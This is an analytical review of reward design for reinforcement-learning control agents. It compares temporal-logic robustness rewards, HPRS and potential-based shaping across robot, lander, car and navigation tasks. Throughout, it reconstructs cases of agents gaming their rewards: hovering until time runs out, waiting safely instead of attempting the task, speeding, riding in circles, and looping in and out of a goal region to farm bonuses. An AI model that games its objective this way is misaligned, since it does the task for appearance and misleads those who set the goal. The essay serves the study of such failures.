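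In Swimmer, where the agent controls a chain of three segments in a fluid, the agent trained on ordinary robustness finished behind its starting point, yet its robustness equalled that of the agent that swam forward. It also kept its joint angles within the limits in all 100 test episodes. Singh and Saha say only that it was unable to move despite its effort. The formula requires forward speed at some moment in each short window, so a swimmer can satisfy it indefinitely by surging forward and sliding back. If that is what happened, the agent found a gap in the formula itself, and robustness alone would not distinguish the two swimmers. A third swimmer, trained on another version of robustness, moved in a U-shape, covered almost no distance and kept its joints within the limits in only 3 of 100 episodes.

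SSS replaces the minimum with a value between the minimum and the average. For n margins it is

( sum of the margins − δ · erf(μδ) ) / n

where δ is the gap between the largest and smallest margins, μ is a constant that Singh and Saha set to 0.3, and erf is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. When all margins are equal, improving any of them raises the result, so nothing is masked. But a trajectory that violates one clause can now get a positive score. If an arm clips an obstacle by 0.1 and has a margin of 1 at the goal, SSS gives about 0.25. An arm that satisfies both clauses with margins of 0.05 gets 0.05. The trade between goal and collision that the formula was meant to rule out has returned.

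Singh and Saha cite a proof by Várnai and Dimarogonas that no version of "and" can be smooth, have the right sign and return m when every margin is m. For SSS, they gave up the right sign, arguing that a reward only has to lead to good behaviour. This seldom did harm in their tests: agents trained on SSS satisfied the safety clause in all 100 episodes on four robots and in 99 on Swimmer. However, they chose SSS's constants by experiment and took those of the alternatives from earlier papers, which may explain some of its lead.

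*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) presents a method that avoids computing robustness during training. The method first constructs a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, such that any trajectory that stays inside it satisfies the formula. The agent observes the time as well as its own state, and its reward grows as it gets closer to the tube's centre. The paper does not test a hand-crafted reward. It compares the method with others in a table of features, and with an analytical controller on a spacecraft task.

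For box-shaped tubes, the reward is a weighted sum of the margins in each dimension, with weights chosen by the designer. This removes masking, but a well-centred pole can make up for a cart that is out of place. In the paper's cart-pole test, which used a box-shaped tube, the cart briefly left the tube between seconds 10 and 12, then returned. Jagabathula and colleagues present the recovery as an advantage over analytical controllers, which can break down at the boundary, but concede that such an excursion could cause a collision in other settings. Without the weights and the returns, we can't tell whether leaving the tube earned a higher return. Leaving it also doesn't prove that the cart-pole system violated the formula, since staying inside the tube is only one way to satisfy it.

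### A wide margin against a sure success

In the earlier robot arm example, average robustness slightly favoured a policy that failed half the time, but the preference can be much stronger. Suppose wind makes a drone's flights vary. One policy succeeds 60% of the time with a margin of 1 and otherwise narrowly fails, scoring about 0. Another always succeeds, with a margin of 0.1. The averages are about 0.6 and 0.1, so an agent that maximises average robustness should choose the policy that fails 40% of the time. With failures this narrow, it should prefer that policy at any success rate above about 10%. At a 60% success rate, the failures would have to score below −1.25 on average for the agent to prefer the reliable policy.

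A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure ranks the policies correctly, with averages of 0.6 and 1, but gives an untrained policy little to learn from. Capping the margin at 0.1 also ranks them correctly here, with averages of 0.06 and 0.1, but the designer has to choose the cap.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that their own reward has this problem. They prove that a policy's chance of satisfying the specification is at least its expected score divided by the best possible score, where the score combines the final robustness with any safety penalties. If the best possible score is 1, this guarantees a success rate of at least 60% for the first policy above and at least 10% for the second, although the second never fails. The result is much stronger when actions have deterministic outcomes. If the agent then has finitely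 many actions and can achieve a positive score from every starting state, every policy that maximises the return satisfies the specification with certainty.

### Repairs with temporal behavior trees

A temporal behavior tree has STL formulas at its leaves and operators that combine them at its branches. A sequence node requires one behavior and then another. A parallel node requires at least a set number of its branches to succeed over the same period, and a fallback node accepts any of several alternatives. Researchers developed these trees to monitor systems, and Krsmanović and Finkbeiner adapted them for training.

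Krsmanović and Finkbeiner replaced one operator from the original trees because specifications that use it are trivial to satisfy. The operator allows "up to n repetitions" of a behaviour. This is useful for monitoring, but an agent can satisfy "patrol up to three times" by not patrolling at all. The new operator divides the trajectory into the required number of segments and uses the score of the weakest one, so a missing lap counts against the agent. They don't report training an agent on the old version.

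Their reward is based on how the robustness changes. If Φₜ is the robustness of the trajectory up to step t, the main part of the reward at that step is

α(γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

where α sets the scale and γ is a discount factor. When γ is 1, the intermediate values cancel over an episode and leave α times the final robustness minus the initial one. The agent gets feedback on the way, as with BHNR, but cannot pile up reward by lingering in a good position.

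On its own, a safety clause such as "always avoid the hazard" gives a robot no incentive to leave a hazard it has entered. If the robot goes 0.2 inside, the clause's margin stays at −0.2 or lower for the rest of the episode, even if the robot leaves. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty, proportional to the depth of the violation, for every step the robot remains inside. With their coefficient of 0.5, a robot 0.2 inside loses 0.1 per step.

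The score is still the minimum of the goal and hazard terms, so a trajectory that enters the hazard can never score above zero, while a safe route to the goal can. Time at the goal therefore can't make up for a violation, although it could under the robot arm's +5/−2 reward.

To address masking, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner add a potential-based shaping term that rewards progress in every branch of a parallel node. The main experiments don't test this term, because the method applies it only to parallel nodes without a safety clause, and both parallel tasks have one. When they applied it to these tasks anyway, the success rates rose from 0.85 to 0.89 and from 0.64 to 0.70, but both increases were smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

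They trained agents on four tasks in a grid world and two in which a point moves continuously in a plane. Each method was trained for 2 million steps with 20 random seeds. The trees also supplied a curriculum, in which the agent practises parts of the task before the whole. The table gives the share of test episodes with positive robustness on the four harder tasks.

| Method | Red, then blue | Patrol, three laps | Reach and avoid, grid | Reach and avoid, continuous |
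|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior tree with curriculum | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Earlier STL robustness reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Automaton reward of Hahn and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Automaton-based curriculum (AGCL) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Separate policies for subtasks (SPECTRL) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 1 on completion, otherwise 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

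None of the baselines is a hand-shaped reward with distances and penalties. The nearest is the reward of 1 on completion, which has no weights to tune and gives the agent no guidance along the way. The experiment also scores agents with the formula. It therefore compares ways of learning from a formal specification and can't show whether hand-crafted rewards lead to more gaming.

The safety penalty mattered on the continuous task, where the curriculum without the penalty scored 0, the penalty without the curriculum scored 0.37, and the two together scored 0.64. In the grid world, collisions ended the episode before the penalty could apply, so removing it changed nothing. The penalty also reintroduced a weight that has to be tuned. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the continuous result from 0.64 to 0.20.

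The main experiments also don't quite meet the conditions of the proofs. The proven relation between reward and satisfaction holds exactly only when the γ in the reward matches the learner's discount factor, but the main runs used a γ of 1 and a discount factor of 0.995 per step. When Krsmanović and Finkbeiner matched the two, success on the continuous task fell to 0. A possible reason is that a success at the end of a full 300-step episode loses most of its value, since 0.995^300 is about 0.22.

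On that task, 8 of the 20 trained agents succeeded in at least 90% of their test episodes, and 2 succeeded in none. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner used the tree to find which part of the task went wrong. Among the 12 weaker agents, the most common problem was avoiding the hazard, and 6 also had trouble reaching the goal. Under the reward as they analyse it, entering the hazard can't score as well as a safe success, so these agents probably failed to learn the task. The mismatch in discounting leaves some doubt, because a learner that discounts may favour a quick route through the hazard over a longer safe one.

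## Eight control tasks under six reward schemes

In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight simulated control tasks with six rewards each. One of the six was the environment's original reward, which experts had shaped by hand. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner did not compare their behavior trees with a hand-shaped reward.

The other five rewards start from the same list of requirements for the task. TLTL is the end-of-episode robustness reward from the robot arm paper. BHNR scores short stretches of the trajectory. Two more add up a score for each requirement, one with equal weights and the other with weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort. The last is Berducci and colleagues' own method, hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS).

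A cart has to carry a pole past an obstacle hanging over the track, which means letting the pole tip and then righting it. A lunar lander has to avoid an obstacle to reach its pad. A two-legged walker has to cross flat ground in one task and, in a "hardcore" version, ground with holes and obstacles. A race car has to complete a lap, alone in one task and behind a second car in another. The four-legged Ant and a humanoid robot each have to walk to a goal. Berducci and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination of task and reward and tested each agent in 50 episodes.

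### Requirements in order of importance

The designer writes each requirement as a condition p on the state, with one of four operators in front.

| Operator | When an episode meets the requirement | Class |
|---|---|---|
| ensure p | p holds at every step | Safety |
| achieve p | p holds at some step | Target |
| conquer p | p holds from some step until the end | Target |
| encourage p | Always, though more steps with p are better | Comfort |

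The first three operators are "always", "eventually" and "eventually always" under other names. "Encourage" differs because no behaviour can violate it. A task has exactly one target and any number of safety and comfort requirements. Safety comes first, then the target, then comfort, so the designer sets priorities by choosing operators instead of assigning weights.

The race car has seven requirements. It must never touch the walls (safety) and must complete a lap (target). The comfort requirements are to stay near the centre line, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently and change commands smoothly. An earlier preprint, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021), gives the speed limits as 2 and 3.5 metres per second.

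The base reward is 1 for every step on which the target condition holds and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the agent breaks a safety requirement, runs out of time or, under "achieve", reaches the target. On harder tasks an untrained agent almost never sees this reward, so HPRS adds a bonus at every step. The bonus is the change in a quantity Ψ, called the potential:

Ψ(s) = Σ over requirements φ of [ r(φ, s) × product of r(φ′, s) over all φ′ that outrank φ ]

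Here r(φ, s) is the score of requirement φ in state s. The score is 1 if the state meets the requirement. If it doesn't, a safety requirement scores 0, and any other requirement scores 1 minus the ratio of the shortfall to the largest possible shortfall.

Suppose the car is halfway round the track, clear of the walls, and driving at 1 metre per second. It meets the four comfort requirements other than minimum speed. It is half a lap short of the target, out of a possible one lap, so the target scores 0.5. It is 1 metre per second below the minimum speed, out of a possible 2, so that requirement also scores 0.5.

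| Requirement | Score | Product of higher-ranked scores | Contribution to Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay clear of the walls | 1 | none | 1 |
| Complete a lap | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keep above the minimum speed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Other four comfort requirements | 1 each | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | | | 3.75 |

If the car speeds up to 2 metres per second, its potential rises to 4 and it earns a bonus of 0.25, plus a little for the ground it covers. If it hits a wall instead, every term becomes 0 and it loses 3.75. Dividing by the largest shortfall cancels the units, so choosing degrees or radians makes no difference here, though it mattered a lot for the quadrotor. Ψ is a sum, so one comfort requirement can't mask another.

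Despite the ranking, a comfort requirement can outweigh progress around the lap. When the car has covered 90% of the lap, failing one comfort requirement completely subtracts 0.9, while covering the last tenth with every comfort requirement met adds only 0.6. The number of comfort requirements therefore acts as a hidden weight. In an early version of the preprint, Berducci and colleagues say they considered a strict order, in which any gain on a more important requirement outweighs everything below it, but found it too restrictive.

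### A judge made from the same requirements

Each reward has its own scale, so Berducci and colleagues compared the agents using a separate policy-assessment metric, F, which no agent trained on. An episode gets 1 for meeting all the safety requirements, ½ for meeting the target, and up to ¼ for comfort, in proportion to the average share of steps on which the comfort requirements hold.

An unsafe episode can score at most 0.75, so every safe episode beats every unsafe one. This matches the stated priorities, but it also gives high scores to agents that stay safe without completing the task. A lander that hovers comfortably until time runs out gets 1.25. A lander that either lands comfortably, for 1.75, or flies comfortably until it crashes, for 0.25, has to land in more than two thirds of its episodes to average better than the one that hovers. Berducci and colleagues also separately report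 the share of episodes that were safe and the share that were safe and reached the target.

| Task | Expert reward | TLTL | BHNR | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
| Lunar lander | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.00 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
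| Walker | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.00 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| Walker, hardcore | 0.84 / 0.29 | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| Car alone | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.97 / 0.73 |
| Car behind another | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
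| Ant | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.07 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Humanoid | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.74 |

(The first number in each cell is the share of safe episodes, and the second is the share that were safe and reached the target.)

On safety plus target, the expert reward beat both TLTL and BHNR in all eight tasks. Any bias in the evaluation should favor TLTL and BHNR, because they are built from the same requirements as the evaluation, so their loss is more convincing. The two success rates are also hard to object to, since anyone watching the car would count crashes and finished laps.

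The choice of metric matters more when comparing HPRS with the expert reward. On safety plus target, each wins four tasks. Berducci and colleagues' claim that HPRS comes within 5% of the best reward in every task holds only for a third column of their results, which multiplies success by comfort. On the humanoid, the expert reward scores 0.99 to HPRS's 0.74 before that multiplication and 0.23 to 0.28 after it. Berducci and colleagues set the comfort limits themselves. HPRS trains on those limits, but the expert reward predates them, so its agents were scored on limits they had not been trained to meet.

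The largest gap in HPRS's favour, 0.85 against 0.29 on the hardcore walker, also needs careful interpretation. The walker trained on the expert reward stayed safe in 84% of episodes, so in more than half of all episodes it stayed up but didn't finish. Berducci and colleagues had cut these episodes to 500 steps, which the early version of their preprint describes as a departure from the original task. A steady but slow walker could therefore have run out of time, whereas HPRS trained with a minimum-speed requirement. Berducci and colleagues also added the obstacles in the cart-pole and lander tasks, and they describe the expert reward only as the original one, without mentioning any adaptation.

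Some choices helped the expert reward instead. For the tasks trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm, the researchers tuned its settings on the original environments and rewards, then used the same settings for every reward scheme. They also wrote their own implementations of the rival methods, and acknowledge that the lack of a common framework makes exact reproduction difficult.

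A revision of the preprint covers five of the eight tasks and reports the same success rates for them as the journal version, which adds the cart-pole, Ant and the humanoid. The early version reports different results, from five training runs per reward. On safety plus target, the lander scored 0.50 with the expert reward and 0.98 with the forerunner of HPRS, compared with 0.72 and 0.91 in the journal version. The results for the weighted sum changed most. With the same weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, it reached the target safely in none of the cart-pole episodes and 6% of the lander episodes in the early version, but in 78% and 91% in the journal version, so the two versions support very different conclusions about weighted sums. The early version summed the robustness of every requirement at each step. If the journal version calculated or awarded its terms differently, that could explain the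 change.

### Haste and caution

Berducci and colleagues report that some agents trained on TLTL and BHNR rushed at the target and broke the safety requirements, while others were so cautious that they never completed the task. They attribute both failures to masking.

With the TLTL reward, the lander, the hardcore walker, Ant and the humanoid were safe in at least 92% of episodes but never reached their targets. With the BHNR reward, the cart-pole, the lone car and the humanoid were never safe.

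In the early version of the preprint, Berducci and colleagues describe a cart, trained on the robustness of the whole formula, that moved quickly to the target and then couldn't keep its pole up. Masking explains the speed fairly well. While the cart is far from the target, distance is the worst margin, so tilting the pole doesn't lower the reward until the pole is about to fall. The episode also ends as soon as the pole passes its limit, which keeps the violation small. Dropping the pole at the target might score −0.01, while waiting safely half a unit away scores −0.5. Keeping the pole up at the target would score at least 0, so the cart didn't game its reward, but the reward barely distinguished a fall from a success.

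The cautious lander is harder to explain in this way. While the lander is safe but away from the pad, the target requirement has the worst margin, so no other requirement masks it and moving closer should raise the robustness. It is therefore unclear whether the lander gamed its reward or failed to learn.

Comparing the landers' returns gives different answers with and without discounting. Berducci and colleagues don't report the returns, so the comparison needs some assumed numbers. Suppose the cautious lander stays 0.5 from the pad until time runs out, which gives a robustness of −0.5. A second lander succeeds in 91% of its episodes, as the HPRS lander did, and scores about 0 in each of them. In the other 9%, it crashes 0.5 from the pad after 100 steps and also scores −0.5.

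| | Cautious lander | Lander that succeeds 91% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average return without discounting | −0.5 | −0.045 |
| Average return with a discount factor of 0.99 | −0.0012 | −0.016 |

The cautious lander counts as a failure to learn only if rewards are not discounted, in which case the second lander earns far more. The learning algorithm discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, and an episode could last 600 steps. A reward at step 600 therefore counts for 0.99^600, or about 0.0024 of its full value, whereas a crash at step 100 counts for 0.37. Hovering delays the bad score until it counts for almost nothing. With these numbers, trying to land has a higher discounted return than hovering only if the lander succeeds in more than 99% of its episodes.

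The cautious lander therefore did what its reward favoured, judged by the return that the algorithm was maximising, and that counts as gaming. The flaw comes from giving a discounting learner a single reward at the end of a long episode; the formula itself ranks every safe landing above every failure. The problem didn't arise when Li and colleagues used TLTL with an algorithm that weighted whole trajectories by their total reward. On each task, all six arms used the same learner, as a fair comparison requires, but that learner suited TLTL badly.

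The comfort requirements could also have rewarded caution. Berducci and colleagues say that the TLTL arm trained on the conjunction of the requirements, but they don't say how "encourage", which no episode can violate, entered that conjunction. If they treated it as "always", one sharp turn around the obstacle would make a successful landing count as a violation, and a gentle hover might have scored better even without discounting.

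BHNR's crashes may have a different cause. Berducci and colleagues interpret them as excessive eagerness, but a reward that is negative at every step gives an agent a reason to end the episode. Suppose each stretch scores minus the fraction of the lap still to go. At 2 metres per second on the shorter of the two training tracks, with ten decisions a second, a lap takes about 106 steps and the rewards total about −53. If the car hits the wall after 10 steps, they total about −10. Discounting changes these totals to about −39 and −9, so crashing still scores higher. If BHNR worked like this, the car that was never safe had gamed its reward. But BHNR used a variant of robustness, and without the actual rewards this remains a guess.

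A weighted sum can have the opposite problem, since positive rewards at every step encourage an agent to stay alive. In the early version of the preprint, Berducci and colleagues describe carts that stayed in the safe area to collect reward and never tried to pass the obstacle. This happened with both the weighted sum and a variant of their own method that used the minimum within each class. Under the weighted sum, the cart was safe in 93% of episodes but never reached the target.

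Here too, one can estimate whether waiting earned the cart more than trying to pass the obstacle. Suppose each requirement scores 1 when the cart meets it, and the target scores 0.5 while the cart waits. With three safety requirements at full weight, the target at half weight and comfort at a quarter, the cart earns 3.5 per step for waiting and 3.75 at the target. Over 400 steps, waiting earns 1,400. Trying to pass the obstacle earns at most 1,500 if it works, and about 175 if the cart crashes at step 50. The attempt has to succeed more than 92% of the time to earn more than waiting on average, and the best cart in that version succeeded in 59% of episodes. On these assumptions, the cart gamed its reward by waiting.

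The designers present the waiting as a failure to capture the objective, but on their own metric the waiting cart scores only slightly below the best cart. The waiting cart, which was safe in 93% of episodes, averages at most about 1.18. The best cart, which was safe in 79% of episodes and succeeded in 59%, averages at least about 1.23.

### Driving without the comfort requirements

Berducci and colleagues also trained HPRS agents without any comfort requirements. They then measured the share of time for which each agent met the requirements that they had left out. For the lone race car, Berducci and colleagues report:

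| Comfort requirement | Trained with comfort | Trained without comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Keep below the maximum speed | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Keep above the minimum speed | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Stay near the centre line | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Steer gently | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Change commands smoothly | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Without the comfort requirements, the car broke its speed limit almost two thirds of the time. Its formal specification stated the safety requirement and the target precisely but left out how the designers wanted it to drive. Speeding also increased the car's return. The reduced potential is 1 plus the fraction of the lap completed, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a lap of 57 steps gives a return of about 1.33 and a lap of 71 steps about 1.21. On the shorter track, these laps correspond to 3.75 and 3 metres per second, one above the limit and one below it. Without discounting, both laps would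 return 2, which would make the speeding the weaker form of gaming.

This is the closest the paper comes to a controlled demonstration of gaming. The learner, the car and the method of computing the reward stayed the same, and only the list of requirements changed. Both lists were formal, so the difference can't be due to the notation.

With the comfort requirements restored, however, the car fell below its minimum speed about half the time, perhaps because slower driving made it easier to steer gently and stay near the centre. A car can't be too slow and too fast at once, so adding the two speed figures and subtracting 1 gives the share of time it spent within both limits. That share rose from 0.25 to 0.47. For the car that followed another, the same calculation gives the share of time it spent between its minimum and maximum comfortable distances, which was 0.46 without the comfort requirements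 and 0.45 with them. The requirements moved this car's errors from one side of the range to the other without reducing them.

The effect was large elsewhere. The walker kept its body near level 80% of the time with the comfort requirements and 33% without them. Ant kept its joints within their limits 55% of the time, up from 1%. But Ant and the humanoid hardly ever reached their minimum speed, whether or not the reward included that requirement. Berducci and colleagues say the smoother driving made the policies suitable for real hardware. They ran HPRS policies on small race cars, and one policy completed a full lap. They don't report testing policies trained with the other reward schemes on a real car.

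### A guarantee for a discount factor of 1

Berducci and colleagues prove that the HPRS bonus, a form of potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged. Their proof assumes a discount factor γ of 1, so the bonus is Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), where s′ is the next state. But they list a discount factor of 0.99 for training on the cart-pole, lander and walker tasks, and the preprint gives the same figure for the cars. When γ is below 1, the general theorem on potential-based shaping requires a bonus of γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s), so the proof doesn't cover the training they describe.

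The comfort results suggest that the mismatch matters. Comfort requirements appear only in the bonus. If the bonus can't change which policies are best, adding them can at most help the agent choose between policies that are equally good without them. Written out for an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of the bonuses is

−Ψ₀ + γ^(T−1) Ψ_T + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Ψₜ, with t running from 1 to T − 1

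When γ is 1, the last part disappears, so only the first and last states count and a car that speeds in the middle of the lap loses no reward overall. When γ is 0.99, the agent in effect receives 1% of its current potential at every step, so comfort during the lap is also rewarded. The car's good behaviour may therefore be partly due to the departure from the theory.

The same departure can also reward bad driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compared a car that crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. On the longer training track, a lap at 2 metres per second lasts about 258 steps. A car that meets every comfort requirement raises its potential from 1 to 4 over half a lap, then loses all 4 when it crashes. Without discounting, its total is −1, which is correctly lower than the parked car's 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the late loss shrinks to about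 1.1 while the gains are still worth about 1.7, so the crashing car earns about 0.6 and beats the parked one. Completing the lap earns about 2.2, so an agent that can finish safely should still do so, but one that can't yet finish has more reason to drive and crash than stay parked.

The proof also has a gap when the discount factor is 1. The total bonus then equals the final potential minus the initial one, so it depends on the episode's final state. For the best policies to stay the same, the potential has to return to a fixed value, normally 0, once the episode is over, but the published definition doesn't require this.

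A humanoid that stops 90% of the way to its goal, with comfort scores that add up to 4.5 out of 5, ends with a potential of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.95. One that arrives less comfortably, with comfort scores that add up to 2.5, ends with a potential of 4.5 and receives the base reward of 1, for a total of 5.5. Stopping short therefore gives a higher total, although the base reward ranks arriving first. In the experiments, the humanoid trained with HPRS stayed safe in 99% of episodes but reached its goal in only 74%, whereas the humanoid trained with the expert reward reached it in 99%. The HPRS humanoid may have stopped short because that gave a higher return, or it may have walked too slowly to arrive in time. Berducci and colleagues don't report the returns that would show which happened.

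## Shaping bonuses from automata and from hand-crafted potentials

HPRS, like many hand-crafted rewards, gives an agent a bonus for making progress. If the agent can lose progress without penalty and regain it, it can collect the same bonus indefinitely. This is the best-known exploit of shaped rewards, and researchers have documented it in a bicycle simulation and in a robot that searches simulated homes. A theorem from 1999 specifies which bonuses prevent it, whether they come from a person or an automaton.

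### Riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function gave the agent a bonus for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their explanation that the reward function rewarded this circling.

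Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each metre it gets closer, with no penalty for moving away. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and takes it back during the other half, so each lap earns about 60. Riding to the goal earns 1,000 once, but 17 laps earn about 1,020, and the agent can keep circling.

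In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) found a less obvious version. Their agent receives a photograph taken somewhere in an unfamiliar simulated home and has to find the place and stop within a metre of it. They started with a reward that other researchers had written by hand. It gives 5 for stopping within a metre and another 5 for facing the goal at that moment. It also rewards getting closer, penalises moving away by the same amount, and subtracts 0.01 per step. When the agent is within a metre of the goal, it also rewards turning towards the goal and penalises turning away, in proportion to the angle. When the agent is farther away, the direction it turns doesn't affect the reward.

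The agent learned to enter the circle, turn to face the goal, leave, turn around outside and come back in, without ever ending the episode. If a round trip takes 20 steps and the agent is rewarded for half a turn, or π radians, its net reward is about 3.14 − 0.2 = 2.94 after the step penalty. Four trips yield more than the reward of 10 for finishing properly, and a 1,000-step episode allows 50 trips.

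Yadav and colleagues recorded both the training reward and success at the task. After about 300 million training steps, the reward rose sharply while the success rate and the efficiency of the agent's routes dropped. This is one of the clearest cases of gaming in the literature on shaping, and identifying it doesn't require reconstructing the returns.

They fixed this by treating the angle as π everywhere outside the circle, so that an agent loses all the reward it gained by turning when it leaves. With the same network, the success rate rose from 76.5% to 82.0%, and a score that also accounts for route length rose from 44.1 to 58.7. These figures probably understate the harm from the exploit, because the paper reports each agent at its highest success rate during training. With a smaller network, the fix raised the route score from 27.9 to 33.5 but left the success rate almost unchanged,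 at 59.9% against 60.6%. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the exploit because it only appears in larger experiments. Both rewards were hand-crafted, so the comparison tests a change to one bonus, not whether temporal-logic rewards work better than hand-crafted ones.

### Why a potential pays nothing for a lap

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the theorem behind potential-based shaping. It concerns a bonus of the form

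F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′, where Φ is the potential and γ the discount factor. A policy is optimal with this bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. They also proved a converse: any other kind of bonus may lead to suboptimal policies, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that were not of this form.

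To see the difference, suppose states A, B and C have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, and the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A. Like the bicycle's reward, the plain bonus in the table rewards gains in potential without penalizing losses.

| Move | Plain progress bonus | Potential-based bonus, γ = 1 | Potential-based bonus, γ = 0.9, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
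| C to A | 0 | −2 | −1.62 |
| Whole lap | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the move from B to C gives a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, which the learner multiplies by 0.9 because it arrives a step later. If the designer leaves γ out of the bonus but the learner still discounts by 0.9, each lap yields a total bonus of 1 + 0.9 − 1.62 = 0.28, so circling is again slightly rewarded. HPRS omits γ, and so does the repaired navigation reward, although Yadav and colleagues saw no further hacking.

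The same cancellation happens on any route. When the episode ends and the potential returns to 0, the discounted bonuses add up to minus the potential of the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so, as Klassen notes, nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

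Many learners keep a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the return that will follow. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with Q-values set from the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess, which saves time if it is good and slows learning if the learner has to correct it.

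*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) stops the circling in another way. It rewards an agent for completing simple instructions that help with a harder one, but gives each bonus at most once per episode and deducts the bonuses if the agent completes the whole task. An agent that fails keeps its bonuses, so the reward for completing the task must exceed their sum.

None of this protects against a bad original reward. If the best policy under the +5/−2 reward sends the robot arm through the obstacle, it will still do so after the designer adds any potential.

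### Advice in a six-by-six grid

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) compared a potential derived from a temporal-logic formula with one written by hand. The formula is advice about how to do the task, and a separate reward defines the task, so the agent might do best to violate the advice.

An algorithm turns the formula into a potential by finding every state-action pair from which the agent is certain never to violate the formula and assigning those pairs a constant C. All other pairs get a lower value. The designer chooses these values but doesn't have to match them to the size of the task's reward.

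In the grid experiment, the agent receives 100 for reaching a green cell and then reappears in a random cell. It also reappears in a random cell if it hasn't reached the green one within 100 steps. The task never ends, so the learner maximises average reward per step, without discounting. Jiang and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Formula.** The advice is to move only down or right. Those actions have a potential of 1, and up and left have −1.
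- **Hand-crafted potential.** The potential of a cell is minus its distance from the green cell, as in the grid experiments of Ng and colleagues.
- **Shield.** The agent cannot move up or left at all.
- **No shaping.** The agent learns from the 100 alone.

They ran each method in the open grid, where the advice is correct, and again with a wall added. An agent directly above the wall cannot reach the green cell by moving only down and right. They plotted the reward averaged over every 100 steps and over 100 runs.

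| Method | Open grid, correct advice | Grid with a wall, imperfect advice |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Similar to the hand-crafted potential | Similar to the hand-crafted potential, better than no shaping |
| Hand-crafted potential | Similar to the formula | Similar to the formula, better than no shaping |
| Shield | Best of the four | Never reaches the highest average reward |

The comparison is fair in some respects, since both methods use the same base learner and are scored on the task's own reward, which comes from neither potential. But it could not have shown that one potential leads to more gaming than the other once the agents have finished learning, because both methods are designed to learn the policy that is best for the original reward. They could differ only in how fast the agents learn that policy or in what the agents do while learning. Jiang and colleagues report reward and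 describe no odd behaviour in the grid.

For the formula, the guarantee depends on the learner as well as on the bonus. The formula's potential depends on actions, and the bonus is the potential of the best action in the next state minus the potential of the action just taken. In the open grid, the best action is always down or right, with a potential of 1. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for ignoring the advice. An agent that follows it gets 1 − 1 = 0, while one that moves up gets 1 − (−1) = 2 every time.

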